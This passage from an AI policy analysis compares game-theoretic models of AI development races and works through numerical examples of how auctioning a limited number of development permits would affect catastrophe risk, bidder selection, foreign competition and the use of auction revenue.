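These percentages depend heavily on the 75 percent that Gan started from. He notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk of catastrophe. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, his model cannot reproduce three labs devoting half their computing to research, because they would go faster than that even without a prize for leading. For anyone who accepts the survey estimates, the model supports little more than the direction of the effect.

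Two permit holders might also slow down without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms whose risk of disaster grows as their capabilities move further beyond what safety research can handle. In the pattern of restraint they describe, the firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. According to Gan, they find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. A government that issued only two permits would therefore have good reason to make both firms disclose their capabilities.

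### Whether a smaller field is safer in other models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) is an early model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and can improve its chance of winning by dropping safety precautions. The risk of disaster depends on the winner's precautions. In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger.

Suppose the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If everyone knows, it is 67 percent with two and 83 percent with five.

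The last two figures assume that chance determines each team's capability, an assumption that matters for an auction. When everyone knows how capable the teams are, the leader drops precautions only to stay ahead of the second-best team, so the other teams don't affect the risk. An auction that admitted the best two of five teams would therefore leave the risk at 83 percent. Choosing two teams at random would lower it to 67 percent, because they would usually be less evenly matched than the best two. An auction that picks the strongest developers could miss most of the safety benefit of a smaller field.

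Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can make the race safer. Suppose teams know only their own capability, differences in capability matter five times as much as dropping every precaution, and each team considers a rival's success half as good as its own. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

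Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion close to Gan's using a different model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. If a lab leaves the race, the remaining firms get its computing, whereas in Gan's model that computing leaves with the lab. Their assumption is more realistic for an auction, since excluded developers would still own valuable chips.

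Danger alone may not persuade a developer to leave. In their model, all firms race once their number passes a critical level, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a disaster harms a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose the race carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $500 billion. Each developer's expected loss is $100 billion, five times the $20 billion in profit that each of the five expects. But if one developer's departure would lower the chance of disaster by only two percentage points, leaving would reduce its expected loss by $10 billion and cost it the $20 billion in profit. It would therefore stay, even if it had to pay a fee of up to $10 billion.

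Polborn's earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached nearly the opposite result. In the model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their systems, and looser restrictions make a system more competitive. Two competitors are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful. By Polborn's formula, this holds as long as even the most reckless developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning.

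The difference comes from how developers' risks combine. In Polborn's model, the total risk depends only on the least careful developer. A developer that takes more risk than the rest causes all of the extra danger and has to take all of it into account, however many rivals there are. A larger field only makes a small advantage less likely to win. This fits a danger that one careless developer can cause alone and that a second would not increase. If every additional training programme is another chance for something to go wrong, Gan's variant with a fixed hazard per lab is a better guide. Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of danger, so these models don't justify much confidence in any particular number of permits.

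Fewer competitors can also mean fewer experiments. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may deploy AI too early to get ahead, but may also hold back to learn from rivals' experience. A charge for entry would give firms that hold back another reason to wait.

### Who would win the permits

Suppose a careless developer already holds one of two permits, and two others bid for the second. The two bidders are equally good at research, but one puts a fifth of its budget into safety work that doesn't help it win. If the prize is worth $500 billion, the careless bidder would pay up to $125 billion for the permit and the careful one only $99 billion, so the careful bidder would lose the auction because of safety spending that the government wants.

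An auction also favours optimists. Suppose two of the five developers believe that winning is worth $1 trillion, while the other three believe it is worth $500 billion. The optimists outbid the rest and together spend $500 billion on effort, twice what two of the others would have spent. The auction doesn't reduce total effort in this example, because the other three would have made no effort against the optimists even if entry had been free.

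In Polborn's model, which developers hold permits could matter more than how many do. The developer that values winning most, relative to its fear of catastrophe, determines how much risk everyone takes, because the others relax their restrictions to keep up. That developer is also likely to bid the most, in which case an auction would remove only more cautious developers. Excluding that developer instead would lead all the others to take less risk.

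The best-financed bidder has an advantage too, and how it raises the money can affect its behaviour. In Gan's model, a lab that doesn't win the prize still has a business worth a third as much as the prize, or $167 billion if the prize is $500 billion. If two labs each borrowed to buy their permits and owed $83 billion when the race ended, they would have less to lose in a catastrophe, because they would never repay the loan. Gan's formula implies that each would need about a 6 percent improvement in the chance of survival, instead of 5 percent, before it slowed down. Both would therefore devote more than 11 percent of their computing to research.

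A government could reduce these problems by letting only developers that meet a safety standard bid. Risk-weighted permits like Christoph's could also help, because careful developers would pay less. Both require the regulator to be able to tell how safe a developer is. If it can do that reliably, it could license every developer that passes and would need an auction only to limit their number.

### Developers outside the scheme

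A government cannot easily charge developers in other countries. Suppose three of the five developers are American and two are foreign, and the United States charges each of its own developers $50 billion to enter. In the lottery contest, one American developer pays and the other two drop out. Total effort falls from $400 billion to $333 billion, but the chance that a foreign developer wins rises from 40 to 67 percent. Each foreign developer's expected profit rises from $20 billion to $56 billion, while the remaining American developer keeps less than $6 billion after the fee.

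A law that covers selling AI services as well as developing models could reach foreign companies that want American customers, but not those that sell only elsewhere or work for another government.

Gan leaves out foreign developers, but his results for one lab slowing down alone give a rough idea of the problem. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

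Excluded developers could also merge with permit holders. Armstrong and colleagues see mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, so a government that only wants fewer competitors need not object. It should be more concerned if it wants less research, because the merged company keeps both companies' staff and chips. The forum post *Should there be just one western AGI project* considers a merger of all Western developers. Pooling their computing could increase the American lead over China and so reduce the pressure to race, but China might respond by speeding up too.

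Even without a merger, the excluded developers could rent their chips to the permit holders. In the lottery contest, two permit holders spend a total of $250 billion on effort whatever computing costs, so they do more research when the price falls. If three developers stopped training and rented out their chips, the price could fall. A 37.5 percent drop would let the two permit holders buy as much computing for $250 billion as all five developers had bought for $400 billion. Demand from other customers would probably prevent such a large drop, but total spending could still fall much more than the amount of research.

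### Where the auction money goes

Two permits at $125 billion each would raise $250 billion, and the government could easily undo the auction's effect by spending the money on AI. If it used all of it to subsidize the permit holders' research in proportion to what they spend, total research would rise from $250 billion to $500 billion, more than the $400 billion that five developers would have spent without permits. Returning $150 billion this way would be enough to cancel the reduction.

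Promising to spend the money on the winner's product would also raise effort, because it would enlarge the prize. Paying both permit holders the same amount, whatever they spend on research, would only raise the bids, as an interim prize does.

Christoph would spend the revenue from computing permits on AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies. New data centres could make frontier research cheaper if frontier developers were able to rent them, but the audits would not.

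Giving some of the money back to the firms could also make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that with fewer firms, extra resources may make the race safer by leaving more for safety work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. An auction that takes $125 billion from each of two developers limits the number but provides no support, and may leave them with less to spend on safety.

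The government would have to make sure that the returned money paid for additional safety work. Otherwise, a lab could count its existing safety work towards a grant and spend the money on capability research. Gan calculated what would happen if all three labs had to raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent. They would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing, but the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. That is almost as large a reduction as removing the third lab would achieve, but it depends on enforcing the 25 percent requirement.
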